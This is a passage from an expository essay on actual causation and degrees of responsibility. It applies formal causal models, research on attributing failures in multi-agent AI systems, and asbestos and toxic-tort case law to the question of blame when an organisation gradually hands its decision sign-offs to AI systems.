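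These chains handle preemption if the model includes the right links. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. If it also includes variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's can hit only if Suzy's does not, his throw is not a cause because no chain connects it to the broken bottle.

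The monthly handovers work the same way. If the model contains only the twenty handovers and the organisation's condition at the end of month twenty, all twenty are causes. If it also has a variable for each month that records whether control passes from people to AI, the loss of control is recorded in month fourteen, and no chain connects the last six handovers to it.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, built a different formal version of Wright's test for software agents that must reason about the consequences of their actions. They imagine a village that gets its water from a treatment plant. Waste from either a speaker factory or a medicine factory can pollute the water too heavily for the plant to treat. If both factories discharge waste at the same time, both cause the village to lose its water. If the medicine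 factory starts discharging a few hours later, only the speaker factory causes the loss.

Beckers found a different error when he put Wright's test into equations. Suppose Suzy does not throw her rock and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Suzy's rock does not hit the bottle because she did not throw it, and this lets Billy's rock hit and break the bottle. Each link in this chain passes Wright's test, so the test counts Suzy's *failure* to throw as a cause of the broken bottle. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

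An earlier definition that Beckers developed with Joost Vennekens avoided the error by requiring causes to make a difference. Under that definition, an act is not a cause if the alternative would also have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. But this goes wrong when there is a backup. In one example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while his supervisor waits to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's failure to fire would have led the supervisor to kill the victim, so the earlier definition does not count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death.

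Beckers's solution, the counterfactual NESS definition, compares the routes by which an act and its alternative lead to the outcome. An act is a cause if it leads to the outcome by some route and the alternative would not have led there by the same route or by part of it. The trainee's shot is a cause because it leads directly to the death, while not shooting would have led to it only through the supervisor. When Suzy does not throw, the route to the broken bottle runs through two variables, whether her rock hits and whether Billy's does. If she had thrown, it would have run through the first variable alone, which is part of the same route, so her failure to throw is not a cause.

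The case of the trainee and his supervisor has a parallel in banking. Suppose a bank hands its lending decisions to an AI system, and a competitor would have taken over the same customers and automated those decisions if the bank had refused. The customers would have had automated decisions either way, but on Beckers's definition the bank is still a cause of that outcome. Whether the bank had a good reason to refuse is a separate question.

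Beckers tested his definition on standard examples and left its other properties for later work. The definition does not answer the charge of circularity, because anyone who writes a structural equation has already decided what can cause what. Halpern does not think this is a weakness in such models. People who agree on the definition may still disagree about which model best describes the world, and he thinks they should argue about that. For delegation steps, that would mean arguing about how many handovers are too many and whether a competitor would have stepped in.

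### A yes or no answer

Neither Wright's test nor Beckers's revision measures how much a cause contributed. If the organisation hands over exactly fourteen sign-offs, each is a cause of the loss of control. If it hands over twenty, each is still a cause. Nor does the test distinguish a factory that discharged fifteen units from one that discharged thirteen. The test also applies only after the outcome has occurred, because a sufficient set can contain only conditions that actually existed. An organisation that has handed over two sign-offs and is considering a third has not lost control, so the test cannot be applied to its decision.

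Counting the sets that contain a handover does not give its share. Each of the twenty handovers belongs to 27,132 of the 38,760 sets of fourteen, or 70%, and twenty shares of 70% add up to 1,400%. If the organisation had handed over only fourteen sign-offs, there would be one set, and each handover would have a share of 100%. Halpern's degrees of responsibility do assign a fraction to each cause, but they depend on a further rule for grading causes, which is not part of Wright's test.

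## Whether causation comes in degrees

Halpern worked out the rule for grading causes with another computer scientist, Hana Chockler. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, first ask whether something was a cause at all. If it was, they ask how close it came to being pivotal. A step is pivotal if removing it, with everything else left as it was, would have changed the outcome. They count the fewest other facts that would have had to be different to make the cause pivotal and call that number k. The cause's degree of responsibility is then

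1/(k + 1),

and anything that was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. One voter's choice becomes pivotal only if five of the others switch sides, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters scores 1. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter scores 1/501.

If the organisation hands over all twenty sign-offs on one morning, each handover becomes pivotal when six of the other nineteen are undone, leaving fourteen in total. So k is 6, and each handover has a degree of responsibility of 1/7. The twenty degrees add up to 20/7, or about 2.86.

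### Why the numbers are not shares

Shares of one loss should add up to one loss, however many contributors there were, but these scores add up to more than one. If the organisation hands over exactly fourteen sign-offs, each scores 1 and the total is 14. A fifteenth cuts each score to 1/2 and the total to 7.5. In general, each of n handovers scores 1/(n − 13), so the total is n/(n − 13), which gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

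A score of 1/7 means that six other steps would have had to be removed before this handover made a difference, not that the handover did a seventh of the damage. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that a voter in a 1–0 win and a voter in a 100–99 win both score 1, although the second could say that ninety-nine other people voted the same way. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle, both throwers also score 1.

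Dividing each score by the total gives every handover 1/20. Any rule that treats identical steps alike gives the same 1/20, whether it takes fourteen handovers to lose control or all twenty. The division therefore removes the information about surplus, which was the reason for using the measure.

The measure also has a milder form of the but-for test's bad incentive. Handing over a fifteenth sign-off halves the responsibility of the other fourteen, whereas under the but-for test none of them would count as a cause.

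Timing affects the scores too. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we may suppose that Billy throws and somehow misses, because whether the bottle breaks then depends on her alone. If that is unreasonable given how well he throws, we have to suppose that he never threw, and she scores 1/2. In the same way, if the organisation hands over one sign-off a month, the last six handovers score 0. The first fourteen each score 1 if we may suppose that the later handovers would somehow have left people in control, and 1/7 otherwise.

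Delegation steps differ in size, so a useful measure would have to account for size. Chockler and Halpern suggest dividing a cause's weight by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They mistakenly say that both people score 1/2 without weights. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both score 1 with or without weights. The example works if the porch can't bear even 100 pounds. Each person then scores 1/2 without weights, and the weighted scores are 9/10 and 1/10.

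### Degree of blame

Degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts and how they affect one another. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable the person thought each one was.

Suppose the manager in charge of one sign-off thinks that the organisation is equally likely to hand over ten, fourteen or twenty sign-offs, including hers. Her handover would score 0 in the first case, 1 in the second and 1/7 in the third. Her degree of blame is the average of these, 8/21 or about 0.38. Her beliefs also imply a 2/3 chance that the organisation will lose control and a 1/3 chance that her handover will be pivotal. Her degree of blame equals neither probability, so we can't read it as the risk she added.

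A manager who believed that any number of handovers was harmless would have a degree of blame of 0, like the doctor who did not know that his drug was dangerous, unless we average over what she ought to have believed.

The answer also changes once the harm has happened. In one of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his corn, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before he falls ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. An organisation deciding whether to hand over a sign-off is in Joe's position before Glenn falls ill.

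### Can one thing be more of a cause than another?

Some philosophers doubt that a number like 1/7 measures causation at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) describe Alex Kaiserman's middle position in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?* before rejecting all such measures. Kaiserman thinks that causes produce an effect together, as several people might surround a tree. Alice can't surround the tree more than Bob does, but she can contribute more to surrounding it. Similarly, an event either is one of the causes or isn't, but it can contribute more or less to the causing. He measures this contribution by how close the event came to being sufficient for the effect. On a simple version of this idea, each handover takes the organisation a fourteenth of the way to losing control, whether it hands over fourteen sign-offs or twenty.

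Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, start from Wright's test and count how often an act is a necessary element of a sufficient set. They prefer a generalised form of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. For each voter, the ordinary index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without that voter, then divides this count by the sum of all voters' counts. The twenty handovers have equal counts, so each gets a share of 1/20. Dividing by the total ensures that the shares add up to 1.

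The measures disagree more when the steps are unequal. Suppose the organisation hands over its sign-offs in three all-or-nothing contracts, for twelve, six and two. The first contract is pivotal, because without it the organisation would have handed over only eight sign-offs. The contract for six becomes pivotal only if the contract for two is cancelled, and vice versa. Any of three sets of contracts is enough for the organisation to lose control: the first and second, the first and third, or all three. The first contract is necessary to all three sets, and each of the others is necessary to only one.

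| Contract | Share of sign-offs | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Their degree with weights | Penrose–Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sign-offs | 60% | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 6 sign-offs | 30% | 1/2 | 3/4 | 20% |
| 2 sign-offs | 10% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 20% |

Measured by size or by weighted degree, the contract for six counts three times as much as the contract for two. The two contracts count equally on the other two measures, because either would have been enough to complete the loss that the first contract began.

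The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks conflicts like this show that there are no degrees of causation to measure. Her *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of her article *More of a Cause?* (2019), compares two ingredients of a bean dish. The black beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The dish has only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans came closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro closer to being necessary, and Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more.

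The handovers raise the same difficulty. Each handover is necessary for the loss of control if there are fourteen but not if there are twenty, yet it takes the organisation equally far towards the threshold in both cases. Whether a handover contributes less when there are twenty therefore depends on whether we measure contribution by necessity or by progress towards the threshold.

Sartorio was writing about war, where some theorists argue that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute much less than soldiers to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, those theorists need another basis for distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

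Baron and colleagues add that we can usually replace "more of a cause" with something easier to understand. They discuss an example of Sartorio's in which three people, X, Y and Z, each pour ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and only a drop of Z's remains. X seems more to blame than Z, but we can explain this by saying that X caused more of the pollution, without saying that X was more of a cause of it.

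Their replacement works best when the harm comes in amounts. It would suit gradual disempowerment if human influence declined little by little and someone could measure how much each step removed. It doesn't help with the twenty sign-offs, because the organisation either can or can't take its decisions back, so no handover can be assigned a larger or smaller amount of the loss.

On the other side, Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, notes that people often ask questions that assume degrees of causation, such as which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, support his view with psychological experiments. In one type of study, participants rate how much each member of a team caused its result. If one high score is enough to win a cooking contest and three members score highly, participants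 rate each of them as less of a cause than a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts these ratings closely.

Baron and colleagues suspect that such ratings express how sure people are that something was a cause. Illari and colleagues reply with a study of businesses that dump waste. As the number of businesses rose, participants rated each one as less of a cause but were no less confident, and some were completely certain that a business was a weak cause.

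The experiments are good evidence that people think about causes in degrees, but they don't show which measure is correct, and Illari and colleagues deny that there has to be one. Goh had defended a similar view in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023). Scientists can still use degrees to choose which causes to study or change, for instance among the 108 factors on a well-known map of the causes of obesity. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Even on Illari and colleagues' view, anyone who gives a delegation step a percentage has to say which measure it comes from and why that measure suits the purpose.

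### Decisions that respond to one another

So far the voters and handovers have not reacted to each other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that do. In this kind of model, several agents act over many rounds, each seeing only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens next. They rewrite the model as structural equations and treat chance as a background variable, so they can replay a run with one action changed and the chance events unchanged.

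An older example shows why it matters whether one event is a reaction to another. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. Halpern's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because the victim would have died if we removed the antidote and kept the poison. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Likewise, if one bank automated its lending only because a rival had, it would be a mistake to remove the rival's decision and keep the first bank's.

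Triantafyllou and colleagues found further cases that existing definitions get wrong, and proposed one that takes account of what each agent knew when it acted. They compared the definitions on a card game called Goofspiel. In a version with twelve actions per game, Halpern's definition violated one of their two conditions for at least two actions in most games. Correcting for both conditions changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method of calculating responsibility.

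They also wanted to stop agents from lowering their own scores by taking extra actions that someone would have to undo. One way to do this is to score the agent instead of the action. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for a minimal set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. An agent's score is the largest fraction of such a set that can consist of its own actions. Preventing the loss of control means undoing seven of the twenty handovers, so a department that made five scores 5/7, and one that made seven or more scores 1. An organisation that made all twenty also scores 1, and it can't reduce this by handing over even more. The scores are still not shares, since the scores of four departments with five handovers each would again add up to 20/7.

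Exact scores take too much computation for long sequences, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic wrote a program that searches for causes using a fixed amount of computation. It almost always did better than simpler methods in tests on three card games. But when the record of a game did not contain enough information about the role of luck, a good estimate could be impossible even with unlimited computation. Records of how real institutions came to delegate their decisions are likely to be much less complete than the record of a card game.

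### Finding the step where an AI system failed

Developers of AI agents face a more practical version of the problem. Many systems now consist of several agents, which are programs built on language models. The agents divide up a task, search the web, run code and pass results to each other. When the final answer is wrong, the developer wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step.

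Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them designed by an algorithm. The tasks were real-world questions that required tools such as a web browser. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and step in each run, which took them about 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion.

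The researchers call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. They had a language model look for the decisive error by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake.

Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to find the agent, at 53.5%, but it found the step less often than random guessing. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on the longest, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were close to 0% at finding the step. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not reliably do better. The methods were more useful across many runs, because all three correctly identified the agent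 that made the most decisive errors in the hand-crafted system.

Recent results are better but still poor. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method, used with three different models on the same 184 runs, found the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the right step in 22% to 27%. About 60% of its answers were within three steps of the right one. Some of the apparent improvement at finding the step comes from averaging. Zhang and colleagues weighted the hand-crafted and algorithm-generated systems equally, although the generated ones are easier and make up two-thirds of the runs. Counting every run once would raise their step accuracy from 14.2% to about 16%.

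A model that names the right agent may still blame the wrong action, because an agent may act many times in a run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.90%. Very simple rules also come close to the models on some runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right for 12.1% of the 58 hand-crafted runs, against 17.2% for a GPT-4o judge, a difference of three runs. On the 126 generated runs, the judge was right for 30.2%, against 15.9% for always naming the first step.

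Even for a perfect method, the right answer can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent copies down a wrong figure at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 9. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run, so both are decisive errors, and each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The dataset's rule selects step 3 because it came first. A developer might learn more from step 9, since a better checker would also catch other agents' mistakes. *ReCast* (2026) uses the same rule, but warns that the steps it doesn't select may also contain errors.

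The answer also depends on what we suppose happens after a correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct too. In *ReCast*'s definition, the system runs again from the corrected step and may make new mistakes or repeat old ones. Suppose the run also contains an unrelated mistake at step 12 that would have ruined the answer by itself. Step 3 is still the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, but under *ReCast*'s definition the system may repeat the mistake at step 12 and fail again. If it does, the run has no decisive error, because correcting step 12 alone wouldn't help either. The failure is then overdetermined, like that of a house burned down by two fires. *DCFA* (2026) deals with such runs by choosing the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

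Other researchers look for several steps behind a failure instead of one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several valid explanations, and calls for identifying a set of steps, with a reason for each. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks the steps that contributed to the failure in 88 runs, where Who&When would mark only the first decisive error.

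These approaches fit delegation better than the earliest-error rule does. If the organisation hands over exactly fourteen sign-offs, one a month, each is a decisive error, and under the rule, the first would be to blame. But the organisation could still have taken that sign-off back at any time during the following year.

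## Toxic exposure and other injuries from many sources

A court that awards damages has to go beyond degrees of responsibility and order particular defendants to pay particular sums, which should not add up to more than the victim's loss. Judges have often faced this problem when someone breathed in the same kind of dust at several jobs and fell ill years later.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer owes only a share. If every wrongdoer can pay, the victim receives the same amount either way. If some have gone bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the solvent wrongdoers cover the missing shares, but under proportionate liability the victim bears that loss.

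### Divisible and indivisible injuries

Which rule applies depends largely on whether the injury is divisible. If four men, acting separately, each strike the same person, each man must pay for the wound he inflicted. But if the four blows together also make the victim lose a month's wages, each man is liable for the whole loss, because it is a single injury. Lord Justice Devlin, an English judge, gave this example in 1961. Lord Hoffmann quoted it as the well-known statement of the rule in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

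In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips distinguished divisible from indivisible diseases. Silicosis and asbestosis are divisible because they get worse as a person inhales more dust. Lung cancer from smoking is indivisible because, although the accumulated dose helps cause it, the number of cigarettes smoked doesn't affect its severity once it starts. Malaria is also indivisible, but a single mosquito bite causes it, and living among more mosquitoes only makes that bite more likely.

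Of these, the organisation's loss of control is most like lung cancer. Handovers accumulate until the fourteenth, and later ones cannot make the loss any worse. The shrinking human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is closer to silicosis, at least until the loss of influence becomes irreversible.

The leading British case on mixed dust is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). Wardlaw had a lung disease caused by silica dust from two sources in his workplace, and his employer was at fault for only one of them, a set of swing grinders. Lord Reid held that Wardlaw had to prove only that dust from the grinders had materially contributed to the disease, not that it alone had made him ill. A contribution was material unless it was too small to matter legally. Section 36 of the American Restatement similarly excuses trivial contributions.

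The employer in *Bonnington* paid for the whole disease, although silicosis is divisible, because it never argued that it should pay only for its own dust. In later cases, English judges divided liability for such diseases among employers, often roughly. They still hold anyone who wrongfully contributed to an indivisible disease liable for all of it. Under the same approach, a supplier that wrongfully took over one of the organisation's twenty sign-offs on the morning when all the others were lost too would be liable for the entire loss of control.

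### From contribution to risk

Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, does not fit this scheme easily. Asbestos causes almost every case, and the risk rises with the amount a person inhales. But the disease usually takes at least 30 years to develop, and doctors can't tell which fibres started it. A man who was exposed to asbestos by two employers can't show that either one contributed to his illness.

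The judges who first dealt with this difficulty could build on an earlier case, *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). A worker at a brick kiln developed dermatitis. His employer was not at fault for the dust at the kiln, but it should have provided showers. Without them, he cycled home covered in dust. No expert could say whether he would have stayed healthy if he had washed first. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the missing showers had materially increased his risk. Lord Salmon thought the difference between increasing the risk of a disease and contributing to the disease might interest "students of philosophy" but was "far too unreal to be recognised by the common law".

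In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the judges refused to extend this reasoning to a premature baby who had lost his sight. Of the five possible causes, one was an overdose of oxygen for which the hospital was to blame, and the other four were nobody's fault. The judges held that an increase in one of five different risks was no evidence that the oxygen had done the damage.

The mesothelioma cases reached the House of Lords in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002). Several employers had exposed each worker to asbestos, and it was equally likely that one fibre or many had triggered the disease. Under the but-for test, every employer would have escaped liability. Lord Bingham pointed out that an employer could then have made itself immune from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people who had already inhaled too much asbestos elsewhere. The judges held that a material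 increase in the risk was enough to make an employer liable, provided that the worker had contracted the disease. They stressed that this was an exception, and later cases confined it to competing causes that work in the same way. It can therefore apply to asbestos from two factories, but not to oxygen and a brain haemorrhage.

### Barker and the division of a probability

*Fairchild* left open how much such an employer had to pay. In *Barker*, the worker had inhaled asbestos during six weeks at one company in 1958, about six months at another in 1962, and three short periods of self-employment between 1968 and 1975. The first company was insolvent. The lower courts held the second, by then called Corus, liable for all the damages, less 20% for Barker's carelessness about his own safety while self-employed.

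The House of Lords decided by four to one that Corus owed only its share. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that nobody had proved in *Fairchild* that a particular employer had caused the disease. The employers were liable for creating a risk, so the risk should count as the damage they had done. Although a death can't be split, he thought that "chances are infinitely divisible". For example, someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one, and we can say exactly how much larger.

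Each employer would therefore pay according to its contribution to the total risk. The simplest measure was the length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos. Lord Scott added that once a worker had contracted the disease, the percentages for all the periods of exposure would total 100%. No one else had to pay Barker's own share.

The probability the judges divided is different from the one an organisation faces before it hands over a sign-off. The figures in *Sienkiewicz* show how large the difference can be. Enid Costello worked in a factory from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The trial judge found that general air pollution had given her a risk of 24 in a million and that her employer's asbestos had raised it to 28.39 in a million. The employer had added about four chances in a million. Once she had the disease, the employer's share of the risk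 was 4.39 out of 28.39, or about 15%. The 15% is a share of something that has already happened, and it is almost no guide to how dangerous the factory was.

Lord Scott's total of 100% also depends on how the disease begins. Lord Hoffmann had compared exposure to spinning a roulette wheel, where each spin is another chance for the same number to come up. If a single fibre causes the disease, it must have come from one period of work, so the probabilities for the separate periods add up to 100%, as they do for the ten marksmen with one live round. By 2011 scientists had discredited the single-fibre theory. Lord Phillips noted that a cell probably goes through six or seven genetic changes before it becomes malignant and that asbestos may contribute to several of them. Two employers may therefore both have caused the disease, and if both contributions were needed, the fraction of the risk attributable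 to each would be 100%. A court can still divide damages by years of exposure, but the shares are then a convention for splitting costs and no longer measure the probability that each employer caused the disease.

### Why judges and Parliament resisted

Dissenting in *Barker*, Lord Rodger quoted an earlier judge who had scornfully asked whether, when two dogs had worried a sheep to death, the law should hold "that each dog had half killed the sheep". He thought it equally impossible to say that one employer had one-fifth killed a man and another had one-quarter killed him. The majority avoided this objection only by treating the risk of disease, rather than the disease itself, as the damage. The families had sued over the disease, and none had asked for compensation for a risk. Even the lawyer for Corus had disclaimed the idea that the risk was the damage.

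Lord Rodger also thought the new rule clashed with the law around it. If the damage was the risk, he argued, a worker with the same exposure who stayed healthy should also have a claim, but he had none. Patients could not claim for a lost chance of recovery either. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy of 13 injured his hip falling from a tree, and the hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. The evidence showed he had been 75% likely to be disabled whatever the hospital did. The trial judge thought the delay had deprived him of a 25% chance of recovery, but the House of Lords rejected this approach and he lost.

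Lord Rodger's main objection concerned bankruptcy. Patterson, another worker in the *Barker* appeals, had inhaled asbestos at four companies, and the two that accounted for 83.22% of the time were insolvent, as were their insurers. If judges divided liability by time, his family could recover less than 17% of their loss. Lord Hoffmann thought it unfair to make a solvent company guarantee the debts of the others when there was only a small chance that it had caused the disease. But the courts already made a defendant that had contributed 5% to an indivisible injury liable for all of it, and Lord Rodger saw no reason to treat the victims of mesothelioma worse. Lady Hale took a middle position, agreeing that employers should pay in proportion but holding that they were paying for the disease and not for the risk.

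Parliament sided with the victims within months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole of the damage from mesothelioma, jointly and severally with the others. Percentages of exposure still matter when an employer has paid in full and seeks contributions from the others. The Act therefore decided who should lose money when some of those who created the risk have disappeared, not whether a risk can be divided. Because section 3 covers only mesothelioma, the reasoning in *Barker* still applies to any other disease within the *Fairchild* exception.

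Costello's employer was responsible for about 15% of her risk, but the Supreme Court made it pay for all of the harm. Lord Phillips called the law's consequences for such employers "draconian" and said Parliament had willed them.

### Doubling the risk

The employer had argued that it should pay nothing, because general air pollution was much more likely than its factory to have caused the disease. This argument relies on a rule that courts in several countries have used when medical evidence can't show what caused an individual case. Under that rule, a defendant counts as the probable cause if its conduct more than doubled the victim's risk.

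The arithmetic is simple. Let R be the relative risk, which is the rate of disease among people who were exposed divided by the rate among similar people who were not. For every R cases in the exposed group, one would have occurred anyway and R − 1 are extra. The chance that a given case is one of the extra ones is therefore

(R − 1)/R.

If R is 2, the chance is one half, and if R is larger, the exposure is more likely than not to have made the difference. For Costello, R was about 1.18, which gives the same 15% as before.

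One problem is that an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have occurred without it. Suppose 100 workers in an exposed group fall ill, and 60 would have fallen ill without the exposure. R is then about 1.67 and the formula gives 40%. But the exposure may have made those 60 workers ill years earlier than they otherwise would have been, or combined with something else to start their disease. It could have contributed to all 100 cases, and the count would be the same. As long as the exposure never protects anyone, (R − 1)/R is the smallest possible value for the chance that it contributed to a particular case. A court that treats this number as the actual chance assumes that nobody's illness was overdetermined.

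The cut-off at one half causes problems even when the estimate is accurate. In the same group, all 100 workers would lose, although 40 of them would have stayed healthy without the exposure. If only 45 would have fallen ill anyway, all 100 would win, including those 45.

In *McGhee*, Lord Salmon had objected to results like these. He imagined an employer that raised its workers' risk of dermatitis from 52% to 90% and escaped liability because they would probably have fallen ill anyway. Another employer that raised the risk from 48% to 60% would have to pay. Under the doubling rule, neither employer would be liable, because the extra cases are less than half of the total in both workplaces (38 out of 90 and 12 out of 60), so the rule doesn't produce quite this anomaly. Lord Phillips accepted that judging causation by the balance of probabilities can be capricious.

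The figures also describe groups, but a court has to decide about one person. Lord Phillips discussed an American judge's example of a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. If a taxi of unknown colour knocks someone down, it would be wrong to hold the owner of the blue taxis liable simply because 75% of the taxis are blue, since one firm may, for example, hire worse drivers. He thought an R only slightly above 2 was a tenuous basis for a finding. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), a case about a drug for pregnant women and a child born with a limb defect, the Supreme Court of Texas said that a figure above 2 was not a litmus test.

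The rule works worst when there are several wrongdoers. Lord Phillips imagined four defendants who had each contributed 25% of a victim's exposure. If the risk is proportional to exposure, each of them raised it from 75 units to 100, an increase of one third, so none of them doubled it. A defendant must contribute more than half of the total to double the risk from all other sources, so at most one defendant can meet the test, and usually none will. If a court compared each defendant only with the background risk, all four might qualify. The outcome therefore depends on the baseline, and the data can't show which baseline is correct. Lord Phillips thought it would be fair to hold all four liable anyway. None of the twenty handovers would come close to half of the total, so the rule would clear them all, just as the but-for test does.

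### Every exposure

American judges usually divide causation into general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation, whether it caused this person's disease. Sanders, in *The Controversial Comment C*, found no use of the two terms in a legal database before a 1983 ruling on the herbicide Agent Orange. When a car crash breaks someone's leg, the same evidence proves both. Claims about drugs and chemicals often need separate evidence for each, and they usually fail if the judge excludes the expert on either. The Restatement treats the two as ways of organising the analysis, not as formal requirements. Sanders agrees in theory but thinks victims of toxic substances have to prove both in practice.

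In mesothelioma cases, general causation is rarely in doubt, and the parties argue about whose asbestos was responsible. Some expert witnesses have argued that every exposure is a cause of the disease, because no level of exposure is known to be safe and every exposure adds to the total dose. The claim about safe levels has scientific support, and the claim about total dose resembles the reasoning that makes a cup of dishwater a cause of a polluted creek. But people who have never worked with asbestos also have millions of fibres in their lungs. If every exposure is a substantial cause, then so is breathing the air in the street, and a jury can't use the theory to tell a major supplier from a negligible one.

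The Supreme Court of Texas rejected such reasoning in *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), where a brake mechanic with asbestosis had not shown roughly how much of the company's asbestos he had inhaled. Requiring that estimate was reasonable because asbestosis worsens with dose. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the same court applied a similar requirement to mesothelioma, which very small amounts of asbestos may cause.

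Timothy Bostic died of the disease at 40. As a child he helped his father mix and sand drywall compound, some of it made by Georgia-Pacific, and breathed in the dust on his father's work clothes. Later he cut asbestos cloth at a glass factory, removed pipe insulation, repaired brakes and laid floor tiles. His family sued forty defendants, and by the time of the trial only Georgia-Pacific remained. A jury held it 75% responsible and the glass factory 25%, and the court awarded almost $12 million, including punitive damages. Since the jury assigned no responsibility to the other sources, its 75% can't have been an estimate of how much of Bostic's asbestos came from Georgia-Pacific.

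The Supreme Court of Texas ruled against the family. It accepted that they did not have to meet a strict but-for test, but required reliable evidence that Georgia-Pacific's asbestos had more than doubled Bostic's risk. In *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine*, Gold calls the ruling internally inconsistent because it applies different models of causation to the same facts and contradicts the principle that one wrongdoer's act can cause harm by combining with the acts of others. The doubling rule came from *Havner*, where, if the drug had not caused the birth defect, no wrongdoer had. Bostic's disease, by contrast, almost certainly came from asbestos, much of it from companies' products.

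Gold doesn't claim that Georgia-Pacific should have lost. He says someone might reasonably want to protect the makers of household products from claims about small exposures and still find the court's reasoning bad. He expects such claims to become more common because the workers who inhaled asbestos "like snow" in the mid-twentieth century are dying out, and newer victims tend to have been exposed more lightly, from many sources.

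California chose a more generous rule in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), which concerned a man with lung cancer who had worked around asbestos for more than forty years and sued nineteen defendants. He had to show that, in reasonable medical probability, exposure to a company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose he had inhaled, and therefore in his risk. He did not have to prove that the company's fibres had started the cancer. This is close to *Fairchild*, but California treats such a showing as proof that the company caused the cancer, while the English judges mostly treated their rule as an exception to the need for that proof.

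### Market shares

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California measured a company's contribution by its market share. Women had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and many years later it injured their daughters. About 300 companies had sold it over 24 years, and a daughter usually couldn't find out which one had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to recover damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market.

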